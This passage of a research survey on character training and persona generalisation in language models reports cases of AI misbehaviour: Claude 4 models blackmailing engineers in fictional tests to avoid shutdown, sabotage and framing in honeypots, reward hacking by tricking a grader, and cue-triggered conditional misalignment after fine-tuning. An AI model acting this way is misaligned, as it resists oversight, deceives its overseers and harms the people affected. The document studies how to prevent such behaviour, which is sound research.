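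The retrieved examples differed in content, but every set was there to help the model find the one correct answer, so the many contexts had a common target. Each question also came with its own examples, so the student could in principle infer their content from the question. This test had no contexts that call for different manners of reply to the same request, which would create the conflict in the calculation above.

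### A gate for distilled personas

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, avoid applying one default to every request. They found that prompts telling a model to act as an expert helped with some tasks and hurt others. In one test, a "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate for jailbreak attempts from 53.2% to 70.9%. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, even the shortest expert personas lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%.

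PRISM distils twelve personas into a single LoRA adapter and adds a *gate*, a small classifier that turns the adapter on for some requests and leaves the original model unchanged for the rest. The model generates requests suited to each persona, then answers each one with and without the persona prompt. It compares the two answers twice, in opposite orders, and counts the persona's answer as better only if it wins both times. The adapter learns to reproduce the winning persona answers without the prompt, and the gate learns to predict from the request whether the persona will help.

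All twelve personas share one adapter, so the gate doesn't choose among them. But each persona's training requests were written to suit it, so story requests are mostly paired with the writer's manner and coding problems with the programmer's. The request therefore gives a clue to the persona, which the calculation assumes is missing, and the adapter has few direct conflicts to resolve. PRISM also deliberately builds a version of the "router" that Marks and colleagues thought post-training might produce, although it chooses only between the original model and the adapter.

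With Qwen2.5-7B, an adapter without a gate lowered accuracy on the knowledge test from 71.7% to 67.4%, while PRISM kept it at 71.7%. PRISM also raised a judge's rating of the model's written answers from 7.56 to 7.76 out of 10. PRISM's gate used the adapter for about 6% of knowledge questions and for 73% to 78% of safety requests. The benefit for knowledge was smaller with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, because the adapter without a gate hardly changed their accuracy. In two models trained for step-by-step reasoning, the gate sent over 97% of requests to the original model, so very little of the distilled behaviour reached users.

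Refusal rates are closer to a measure of character than the knowledge scores, which measure accuracy, or the judge's ratings, which measure the quality of answers. The average refusal rate for harmful requests rose modestly in Qwen, from 60.3% to 63.7%, and in Mistral, from 85.5% to 87.0%, and stayed at 52.9% in Llama. Hu and colleagues didn't measure whether the model keeps the same manner when the gate turns the adapter on. If it doesn't, a small change in the wording of a request could switch the model from one default persona to another.

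## Character training with one constitution across many situations

PRISM turns its distilled personas on for some requests and off for others. In character training, the developer wants one character to answer every request. They describe that character in a document called a constitution, then train the model on many different situations. This resembles training on many contexts with a common target, except that the users' requests vary instead of the system prompts.

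Anthropic added character training with Claude 3 in 2024. In *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert quotes Amanda Askell of Anthropic describing the process. Askell wrote descriptions of traits. A model then invented user messages relevant to each trait, answered them and ranked its own answers by how well they fit the trait. Lambert says public research had barely explored the method by mid-2026.

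Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of character training in *Open Character Training*. They trained three small chat models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, on eleven characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and misaligned ones. Each trained model learned only one character, so the experiment can't show whether a model that learns several would keep something in common across them.

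### From a list of statements to a default persona

The method has three stages:

1. A researcher writes a constitution of about ten statements in the first person. The humorous one includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution in its system prompt and answers a range of requests in character. The student answers the same requests without the constitution. Training then makes the student favour the teacher's answers over its own.
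3. The student writes about its own character and holds conversations with a copy of itself. It then trains on 12,000 of these transcripts.

The second stage is a form of context distillation, because the student's training examples leave out the constitution. This stage provides about half of the coverage of different situations. Its requests come from a general dataset and from a new set that brings out each statement in the constitution. Researchers wrote several of the new requests by hand, and a language model expanded them into a longer, more varied list.

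This stage uses *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers. Let π be the student's probability of an answer and π₀ the probability that the student gave it before training. For each pair, the method computes a margin

m = β [ log( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) ]

and minimises −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The margin starts at zero, which gives a loss of 0.69. Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1. If training makes the chosen answer e¹⁰ times as likely and the rejected one e¹⁰ times less likely, the margin is 2 and the loss falls to 0.13. Factors that large are normal for whole answers, since they multiply up from small changes to hundreds of tokens.

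The chosen and rejected answers come from different models, so they differ in more than character. The student can learn GLM's vocabulary and habits along with the character the constitution describes.

For the third stage, the student answered ten prompts about itself 1,000 times each. One asked for a long encyclopedia-style biography, and another for a letter to an earlier version of itself. The nonchalant Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The other 2,000 transcripts are ten-turn conversations between two copies of the model, including a detailed discussion of watching paint dry between two sarcastic copies. Half of the conversations had no set topic, and the other half began with an invitation to reflect.

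### Letting the model choose between traits

A model's description of its own personality is a poor guide to how people perceive it, so Maiya and colleagues used a *revealed-preference test*, which infers preferences from behaviour. A system prompt names two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tells the model to adopt one without saying which. The model answers an ordinary user message, and a judge model decides which trait the first model adopted.

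They repeated this 25,000 times with random pairs from a list of about 150 traits, so each trait came up about 330 times. They summarised the results as Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. If one trait scores *d* points more than another, the model should choose it with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is 64% for a 100-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead.

Training on the loving constitution or the flourishing one, which puts humanity's wellbeing first, raised kind traits and lowered ones like arrogance. The misaligned constitution did roughly the reverse. The constitutions describe only the traits the character has, so the drop in opposing traits suggests the models learned something broader than the listed statements. The scores also spread out considerably, which means the models' preferences became stronger.

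The three models' trait rankings also became more alike. The average rank correlation between them, where 1 means identical rankings, rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

However, all three students learned from the same teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, which was also the judge. Some of the agreement could therefore reflect how GLM portrays a loving assistant, which it would then identify as loving when judging. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and suggest checking the results with human raters and other judges. Training the students on answers GLM produced without a constitution would be another useful control. GLM's general style can't be the whole explanation, though, because different constitutions moved the same traits in opposite directions.

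Measurement error probably matters less. With 330 comparisons per trait, chance would move a typical score by about 20 points, which could change the trait rankings of a model with very weak preferences and lower its correlation with the other models before training.

The test shows which character a model adopts when the context leaves the choice open. Because it always includes a system prompt, it doesn't measure the default persona directly. It also provides little evidence about consistency, since a model could favour warmth on average and still be cold about certain subjects.

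### Telling the model to drop the role

If a character has become the model's default, it should persist when the model is told to stop role-playing. Maiya and colleagues added eight such instructions to 500 requests and trained a classifier to identify which of the eleven characters each answer came from. They compared character training with putting the constitution in a system prompt and with steering the model's activations.

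Prompted characters often reverted to a generic helpful assistant. Steering preserved the characters well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Fine-tuning preserved them best on average, and the full method did better than preference training alone. This test is less circular than the revealed-preference test because the classifier is a separate model.

But the eight instructions aren't equivalent. One tells the model to respond in a way that "feels true to your real identity", and a model whose default really is sarcastic should answer that sarcastically. If it stays sarcastic when another instruction tells it to try very hard to respond neutrally, without any particular style, it is failing to follow a reasonable request. The average over all eight therefore rises with both a firm default and poor steerability, which a developer would want to see separately.

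Another test began with an out-of-character answer from the original model. The user then said "Tell me more", and the trained model replied. The table shows the classifier's F1 score for recognising the intended character in that reply. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Preference training only | With introspection added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
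| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Some models moved back towards their old persona after a single plain answer in the conversation, and introspection training made this much less common. It's unclear which part of that training helped. It added about 8 million tokens to the roughly 6 million used in preference training, and it included conversations of several turns, whereas preference training had used single exchanges. Either the extra training or the longer conversations could have helped, even if self-description did not.

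The result also doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Most of the introspective data consisted of responses to the same ten prompts. Maiya and colleagues found that the self-conversations had much more diverse prose, and report that this improved the models' writing after training. They suggest that future work vary the amount, diversity and source of this data to find out why it works.

Some evidence suggests that a trained character carries over to situations unlike a chat. The misaligned constitution calls for plausible but misleading advice, and after training on it, Llama's accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 67.4% to 53.9%. With the loving constitution, it fell only to 65.3%. But Qwen's accuracy barely changed under the misaligned constitution (74.1% to 73.5%), so this transfer depends on the model.

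### Training for dilemmas the model has never seen

Training a model to show good judgment in new situations is harder than training it to keep the same manner. Anthropic needed good judgment after Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat, while in the scenarios the model worked on its own with tools such as email.

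They compared ways of filling the gap in Claude Sonnet 4 using *honeypots*, scenarios that give the model a tempting chance to misbehave. Here, it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, model doesn't misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
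| Similar honeypots, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, keeping only replies in which it behaved well. This was the most direct approach, but it helped surprisingly little. They then generated replies with a system prompt that encouraged careful ethical thought, and removed that prompt before training. The model behaved well in both sets of replies, but it discussed its reasons more often in the new set.

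In the last dataset, the user has the dilemma and the model gives advice. For example, a security architect asks how far to let software defend a power grid without human approval. The model uses no tools and faces no temptation of its own. Training on this dataset worked as well as training on the largest honeypot dataset and used about a twenty-eighth as much data.

Training on the advice also generalised better. The model trained on it did best on a broader automated audit of misaligned behaviour, while training on honeypots improved honeypot scores but not results on held-out audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose production training included synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the experiment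 comparing advice and honeypot training is better evidence.

Ten thousand honeypots are less varied than they may sound, because in each one the model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. A model can learn to recognise that shared structure. In the extended toy model, the honeypots would count as many contexts that are similar to each other and far from the default.

### Was it the variety?

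Kutasov and colleagues conclude that diverse data is crucial, and combining their methods does improve results. However, their experiments give better evidence that the content of the replies matters than that the variety of situations does.

Claude revised the advice dataset twice as it was being built. It first revised the users' messages and system prompts, partly to make them more varied and realistic, and later revised the replies to fit the constitution more closely. Leaving out the first revision raised misbehaviour to 2%, which was within the margin of error. Leaving out the second raised it to 19%, nearly as high as with no added training. The prompts were already fairly diverse before revision, because the pipeline generated them from several types of situation under each of a list of principles. The lack of a clear effect from the first revision therefore doesn't mean that variety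 is useless.

One experiment varied the training environments. The original reinforcement learning environments contained harmful requests on many topics, mostly with no system prompt or a short one. The researchers kept the user messages the same, but added tool descriptions to some environments and made the system prompts longer and more varied. Honeypot scores then improved somewhat faster.

This result is encouraging, but tools and system prompts changed together, so their effects can't be separated. Some new system prompts also described situations in which helping with the harmful request might be acceptable, which made the task harder. The honeypots also use tools and detailed system prompts, so training may have helped because it resembled the test more closely, even though the model never needed the added tools. The researchers could have isolated the effect of variety by giving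 every example a tool and a detailed system prompt, and changing only how many different ones they used.

### Reasons and self-descriptions

Under the persona selection model, explanations might matter so much because replies that take the same action can give different amounts of evidence about character. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a principled assistant and one that never notices the temptation both refuse to blackmail anyone 90% of the time. The refusal itself is then no evidence of which assistant is replying. But if the principled one explains the ethical problem half the time and the oblivious one does so 5% of the time, each explanation multiplies the odds of the principled character by ten.

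Kutasov and colleagues changed more than the reasons, though. Their best system prompt also encouraged transparency, deference to humans and openness about uncertainty. The revised replies could have worked more because they gave better advice than because of the explanations.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) test wording more cleanly in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wanted models to avoid long shots but still accept good bets. Specifically, they wanted models to value x dollars by the utility function u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), under which a coin flip for $100 is worth the same as a sure $38. They wrote twelve constitutions and distilled each one into two Qwen and two Gemma models, using the same 960 situations. The situations ranged from personal finance to charity, and none used the multiple-choice format of the main test.

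Constitutions that described an identity ("I am risk-averse") worked better in all four models than those that gave procedures ("Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control, I start by…"). Adding worked examples usually made results worse. The situations were the same throughout, so their variety can't explain these differences. Dhoot and colleagues relate the advantage of identity statements to the persona selection model, since these statements are evidence about the character rather than being tied to a situation as procedures are.

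They also changed the format of the decisions, for example by hiding a decision inside a larger piece of work. In the two Qwen models, the best character-trained version then made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original test format. This comparison favors character training because it uses the best of twelve versions, and in the Gemma models the direct methods did as well or better. Character training also had the unintended effect of making all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

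Self-description also seems to help during pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch and inserted short reflections based on a constitution into about 10% of the documents. In their smaller models, first-person reflections made the finished assistant follow the constitution better, while third-person reflections left it close to a model trained without any reflections.

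They also come closer than the other studies to testing a variety of situations. Their standard recipe added reflections to equal amounts of harmful and harmless documents. Adding reflections to only one kind made the model worse at following the constitution and easier to jailbreak. But this may also have halved the number of reflections, which could explain the result.

The timing of the training also matters. Minder and colleagues trained two larger models on the same reflections, one throughout pretraining and the other only near the end. In unfamiliar moral dilemmas, the model trained on them throughout chose the risky option less often, by 19 percentage points. Both models had seen equally varied material, so variety alone can't explain how deeply a model adopts values.

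A model can also learn a description without fully applying it to itself. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of the constitution documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI another name, so part of its good character was evidently tied to being called Claude.

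*Story Imprinting* (2026) suggests why stories about AIs might work. It trained models on stories in which each kind of character had its own habit, such as mentioning bees or crows when told not to do something. The assistant was most likely to pick up habits from characters that resembled it, and a system prompt that made it sarcastic made it more likely to pick them up from sarcastic characters. A small set of stories about characters that resemble the assistant might therefore influence it more than a larger set with more varied characters.

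### How much the model has learned

The amount of training is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. Dhoot and colleagues found that it mattered more than any feature of the constitution they varied. Their Gemma models hardly changed for about the first 2 million tokens, then improved sharply, while the Qwen models improved early and levelled off. A comparison of varied and uniform data at 1 million tokens could therefore find no effect in Gemma because training ended too soon. Kutasov and colleagues also found that blackmail kept falling as they increased their collection of documents to 350 million tokens.

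The straight-line pattern in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* offers a way to take this into account. If *z* converts a rate to the probit scale, the results for unsafe and sycophantic answers roughly follow

z(rate in another domain) = α + β z(rate in the training domain)

with one α and one β for each pair of domains. Tripling the number of training examples, from about 2,000 to 6,000, mostly moved a model along its line. So did changes to weight decay, a setting that discourages large parameters. More data therefore increased transfer mainly because the model had learned the behaviour better in the first place.

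The line also has some predictive value. When the researchers fitted it to four of their five models and predicted the fifth, it explained a median of 94% of the variance for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe answers. But in 7 of 50 tests on unsafe answers, it did worse than guessing the fifth model's average. The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. The study's own judge rated 25.4% of one large set of answers unsafe, compared with 4.3% under a stricter definition from earlier research. The straight-line pattern appeared with both.

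For unsafe advice that spreads from medicine to home repairs, the slope β was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three.

| Unsafe answers in medicine | Elsewhere, early layers trained | Elsewhere, late layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 62% | 49% |

Training the late layers reduces the spread only once the model has learned the behaviour well, as the researchers also found. The slope was lower for the last layers than for the first in all ten pairs of domains with unsafe advice. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the behaviour was about as common outside the training domain as inside it.

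A developer who wants a good character to appear everywhere would presumably want the steeper slope. But the study tested only two bad traits, so we don't know whether good traits like honesty and kindness behave more like unsafe advice or like sycophancy. If they behave more like sycophancy, training in one kind of situation might be enough. The results from Jagadeesh and colleagues support this possibility, since training on health conversations alone improved behaviour in other fields.

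Each model in the study trained on a single domain, so the line could serve as a baseline for testing the effect of variety. Researchers could train one group of models on 2,000 medical questions and another on 2,000 questions spread over medicine, law, sport and finance, with the same character in every answer, then test both groups on cooking. The second group will probably score lower on medicine because it saw fewer medical questions, so comparing the raw cooking scores would be misleading. If the second group's cooking scores are higher than the medical-only line predicts from its medical scores, variety has helped the character spread to cooking by more than the amount learned can explain.

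## What varied training means for stable values

A model that learns a good character from medical questions can also show it when answering cooking questions, and can still drop it when a system prompt specifies a different character. In that situation, the model should change its manner but keep its values.

Suppose a user wants help reading an ex-partner's private messages, and the model plays a patient tutor, a pirate and a brisk hotel clerk under three different system prompts. The tutor kindly explains why it won't help, the pirate refuses in pirate slang, and the clerk declines in one line. The model makes the same decision in every role, though its manner changes. A second model might be courteous in all three roles but supply the instructions when it plays the pirate, which would show that its values are less stable than its manner.

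*Stable values* are priorities that stay the same across contexts, even when tone and role change. They can still lead to different actions when the facts differ. If the system prompt establishes that the user is an investigator with a court order for someone's private messages, a model might reasonably help while caring just as much about privacy. An instruction to talk like a pirate wouldn't justify helping, because it adds no facts about the request.

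### Two lessons a model could draw from variety

Varied contexts could help a model separate values from style. If every refusal in the training data is formal, the data fit the rule "refuse harmful requests" just as well as the rule "refuse harmful requests only when speaking formally". We can write the score for refusing as *v* + *ms*, where *v* applies in every role, *m* is the effect of manner, and *s* is +1 in formal roles and −1 in casual ones. Both *v* and *m* start at zero, and training pushes the score toward 1.

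Training only on formal roles raises *v* and *m* equally, to 0.5 each. In a casual role, the score is then 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the model does not refuse. With equal numbers of formal and casual roles, the updates to *m* cancel out, so *m* stays at 0 while *v* reaches 1, and the model refuses in both kinds of role.

The same equation shows how variety could also do harm. If the model is trained to refuse in formal roles and comply in casual ones, *v* ends at 0 and *m* at 1, so the role alone determines whether it refuses. No developer would deliberately train a model this way on blackmail, but some system prompts legitimately permit swearing, violent fiction or frank medical detail. Janus was trained on thousands of system messages, each of which stated a preference about harmlessness alongside preferences about style and detail. Nearly all the replies in its training data were harmless, but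 a model could learn from this format that harmlessness, like brevity, depends on the prompt.

### Values that held under persona prompts

Oh and colleagues showed that accuracy in mathematics can become steadier across personas while style can still vary, but accuracy isn't a value. Jagadeesh and colleagues come closer to testing values. They added persona prompts to five health and mental health evaluations, where higher scores are better, and compared their model trained on beneficial traits with one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

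| Persona prompt | Ordinary training | Beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Harmful medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Harmful mental health adviser | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful medical persona lowered the ordinary model's score by 0.251 and the other model's by 0.119. The careful persona raised both scores by about 0.09, so the other model still responded to prompts. We would expect these results from a model that has firmer values but is still steerable. But every persona concerned the quality of health advice, and the training data included health conversations. None of the prompts changed only the tone, so the test doesn't directly compare manner with values.

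As a control, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the beneficial traits. On ten representative evaluations, this model did not score significantly better than the ordinary model, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits did so on seven. Varied conversations were therefore not enough without a reward that favoured the same values across them.

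Some of the improvement may reflect greater caution, since refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Caution can't explain all of it, because the model also scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered.

They also fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice to see whether its values would survive further training. Its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison can't separate the effect of rewarding beneficial traits from that of extensive reinforcement learning of any kind.

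Anthropic's experience has been less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Similarly, Anthropic found that training on material similar to a test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits.

The OpenAI results are compatible with this, because an average can improve while particular contexts remain bad. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points across all 53 evaluations but only 3.6 points on the 16 that used data from real users, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The real-user evaluations may have had less room for improvement, but the overall average is still probably a poor estimate of the benefit in ordinary use.

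### Good behaviour by default, bad behaviour on cue

The best evidence that values can depend on context comes from models that learned good behaviour in one kind of context and bad behaviour in another. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions unrelated to cooking. When they reworded three of these questions to mention fishing, seafood or the maritime industry, between 1.4% and 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

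They call this *conditional misalignment*, meaning that the model behaves well on standard tests but badly when the prompt resembles the context of the bad training data. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to general questions after other kinds of training. The cue in the prompt was a coding format in the first three rows and an educational framing in the last.

| Model and training data | Without the cue | With the cue |
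|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

The model's default behavior was almost unaffected even when 90% of the data was insecure code. Dymkiewicz and colleagues similarly found that a small share of examples under ordinary prompts determined whether a model used French by default. Adding good examples to the default context can therefore fix the model's default behavior without fixing its behavior in other contexts.

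The cues also brought out behaviour that was absent from the training data, such as sexist opinions from a model trained only on code, so the context had apparently affected something broader than a coding habit. Training on ordinary chats afterwards helped considerably, leaving only 0.41% of answers misaligned. The effect also depends on the model, since GPT-4o, unlike GPT-4.1, showed almost no conditional misalignment after training on code requested for teaching.

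Inoculation prompting can also leave a model with a tendency that doesn't show in its default behavior. Tan and colleagues reported in *Inoculation Prompting* that other system prompts could bring inoculated traits back fairly easily, including one that described the opposite of what the model had learned to do. They distinguish inoculation from unlearning for this reason.

Dubiński and colleagues found that even prompts asking for honesty could bring out misalignment in inoculated models. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on a few answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with many more ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers to a question in the format of the biographical examples. Inoculation prevented this almost entirely in most training runs when there was no system prompt, but the rate was close to 100% when the researchers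 restored the inoculation prompt. The effect of other prompts was hard to predict. With one loosely related prompt, the model called itself Hitler in none of its answers in some runs and in 90% in others.

When GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions from examples it had written itself, the inoculation prompt later produced misaligned answers to general questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the examples. Related prompts produced no misaligned answers. Training on a model's own answers also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the examples reduced conditional misalignment too, but did not eliminate it.

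These experiments show that a model can learn different values for different contexts, but they don't show that training on many roles causes this, because the researchers put bad behaviour in one part of the data and good behaviour in the rest. A developer could do the same by accident if unnoticed bad examples were concentrated in one kind of task.

### Teaching the boundary before fine-tuning

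O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to create a cleaner boundary. Ordinary words in an inoculation prompt have meanings that overlap with other prompts, so the researchers added a new token to the model's vocabulary and taught the model what it meant. They did this during *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model continues to learn from documents. The main experiment used a Nemotron model with 120 billion parameters:

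1. The model read about 300 million tokens of artificial documents describing AIs that behave unsafely in a context marked by the new token and normally elsewhere. It also read an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text.
2. It learned to hold conversations from examples that did not contain the token.
3. It trained on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with the token in the system prompt. Some versions of the advice also had a harmless style, such as German or Shakespearean English.
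4. The researchers tested it without the token.

The rate of risky advice was 21%, compared with 49% for a model trained on the same advice without the documents or the token. Broader misalignment was 17% instead of 41%. The harmless styles still carried over to the default in varying degrees, so the method did not block everything the model learned alongside the token.

But related words weakened the boundary. When the test prompt described a mode with a name similar in meaning to the token, risky advice rose to as much as 51% and broader misalignment to 37%, close to the rates without any protection. The same prompts had produced almost no misalignment before the training on risky advice, so the words alone did not cause it.

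Using several phrasings of the training prompt had not prevented this. All of them contained the token and placed the model in the same special context, so their wording varied much more than their meaning. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, unsafe behaviour also became partly tied to the format of the instructions that accompanied the training requests.

Some of the benefit had little to do with the content of the documents. Documents still lowered broader misalignment by about 13 percentage points on average when the token marked a harmless change, such as relating everything to baking, or no change at all. Documents about unsafe behaviour lowered it by about 20 points. Conditionalization could explain much of this, because the model could tie the bad advice to a distinctive context.

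O'Brien and colleagues don't recommend the method as a replacement for inoculation prompting. Inoculation with 64 paraphrased prompts gave less risky advice and a similar rate of broader misalignment. The midtraining settings that worked at 120 billion parameters did not work at 30 billion and gave mixed results at 550 billion.

### Making a persona hard to request

If good behaviour by default leaves a bad persona available elsewhere, a developer could try to remove that persona. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, define success in terms of requests. Let E(*c*, *x*) be how strongly the model expresses a persona on average, from 0 to 1, when system prompt *c* requests it and the user asks question *x*. The persona is ε-inaccessible if

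E(*c*, *x*) ≤ ε for every such prompt *c* and every question *x* that gives an opportunity to express it.

The model may still know what a sycophant is and be able to describe one. It should no longer act like one on request.

Methods designed to remove facts did not reliably remove a persona. One made Llama-3.1-8B less likely to reproduce particular impolite answers, but the model was still impolite in different words. Another appeared to remove most of the persona because it had largely destroyed the model's ability to write. Only 19 of the model's 250 answers were coherent enough to score for impoliteness.

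The researchers' own method, PACE, starts with answers to the same questions from the unwanted persona and a desirable counterpart, such as a sycophant and someone honest but supportive. The average difference in activations gives a persona vector. Training then changes the model's parameters to minimise

max(0, *t* − *d* + *m*) + λ(1 − cos θ)

Here *t* is the current model's position along the vector just before it replies to the unwanted prompt, and *d* is the original model's position for the desirable prompt. The first term pushes *t* at least a margin *m* below *d*. The second term uses θ, the angle between the activations for the two prompts in all other directions. It encourages the model to move towards the desirable answer instead of losing the ability to answer.

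The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. A forgetting score of 100 means a judge saw no sign of the persona. For the attacks, another model made five attempts to bring the persona back on each of 50 questions, and the researchers counted only the most successful attempt for each question. General ability is an average over four standard tests and was 68.7 before unlearning.

| Persona | Forgetting, original | Forgetting, PACE | Forgetting, PACE under attack | General ability, PACE |
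|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 | 100.0 | 75.5 | 65.8 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 | 93.6 | 70.5 | 63.9 |
| Impolite | 3.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 63.8 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 64.3 |

PACE made all four personas much harder to elicit by request, but it lowered general ability by about 3 to 5 points. The effect on impoliteness also held for prompts in four other languages. Sycophancy and hallucination, which arguably have more to do with honesty than impoliteness does, partly returned under attack.

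Average scores also can't establish that a persona is inaccessible, because the definition requires it to be inaccessible under every prompt. An average of 93.6 could mean that about a quarter of the answers show a faint trace of the persona, or that 6.4% of answers express it fully and the rest not at all.

Removing a persona gives up some steerability. A novelist may have good reason to ask for a rude character, and a model with stable values could write one without being rude to the novelist. Li and colleagues measure how well the model can still play the desirable counterpart, but that doesn't show whether it can still write convincing villains. Their attacks relied on prompts and conversation, so they leave open whether later fine-tuning would restore the persona.

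### Protecting the default during training

Zhao and colleagues propose protecting the default persona while the model learns under another prompt. Their method, *persona-preserving regularization* (PPR), adds a penalty to the ordinary training objective. For supervised fine-tuning, the loss is

task loss under the training prompt + KL( original model, no system prompt ‖ current model, no system prompt )

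The first term trains the new behaviour under the training prompt, and the second penalises any change in how the model replies without a system prompt. PPR compares two versions of the model, both without a context, whereas the anchoring used in context distillation compares one model's predictions with and without a context.

Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under a plain helpful-assistant prompt, which is close to the default, and behaviour learned under such a prompt normally spreads widely. PPR reduced goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. When the model learned reward hacking from examples, PPR reduced reward hacking under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%. The penalty applied only to replies without a system prompt but also changed behaviour in other roles, which supports the idea that those roles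 share something with the default.

With reinforcement learning, the method did more than confine the behaviour. The researchers added the penalty to their coding experiment, in which Qwen3-4B could trick the grader. They used a weight of 0.05 and made the current model the first argument of the KL divergence. The table compares PPR with inoculation prompting and with an ordinary KL penalty, which limits change under the training prompt. All figures are percentages.

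| Training | Accuracy, programmer prompt | Hacking, programmer prompt | Hacking, no system prompt | Hacking, prompt forbidding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.4 | 49.8 | 41.8 | 53.6 |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1 | 42.7 | 23.3 | 39.1 |
| PPR | 44.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

PPR cut hacking on the four test prompts from 42–55% to at most 0.2%. The ordinary penalty prevented hacking too, but it also discouraged useful changes under the training prompt, so accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. PPR leaves the model freer to change under that prompt.

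The reduction in hacking is much clearer than the advantage in accuracy. Accuracy varied by several points between training runs, and without a system prompt, ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve it at all. Inoculation did poorly here, with hacking rates from 23% to 45%, although it works well in many supervised experiments. The inoculation prompt described the loophole in the grader, so training probably had plenty of successful cheating to reinforce.

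PPR stopped hacking even under the training prompt, although it let goblins flourish there. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the model learns. Supervised examples show the model the behaviour directly, regardless of the penalty. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen hacks that the model tries, so a penalty that makes hacking less likely in every context leaves fewer hacks to strengthen. Some hacking remained under a prompt that openly invited it, up to 7.6% with the lightest penalty tested.

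PPR can also make a hidden problem harder to find. The researchers applied it to the Llama models that had learned from risky financial advice under four unusual system messages. The average rate of misaligned answers fell from 41.5% to 3.1% under other prompts, but went from 61.4% to 62.7% under the training messages. The gap between the two grew from about 20 percentage points to about 60. Someone who tested only ordinary prompts would see a thirteenfold drop in misaligned answers and miss that the training messages still produced them as often as before.

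If the penalty stops the model from learning a bad behaviour, both its default and its values can become more stable. If the model learns the behaviour anyway, the penalty makes its values depend more on context, so a more stable default does not necessarily mean more stable values.

### What a test of stable values must sample

A good test would make the same requests in several kinds of context and measure manner and values separately. The table uses the request for an ex-partner's messages as an example.

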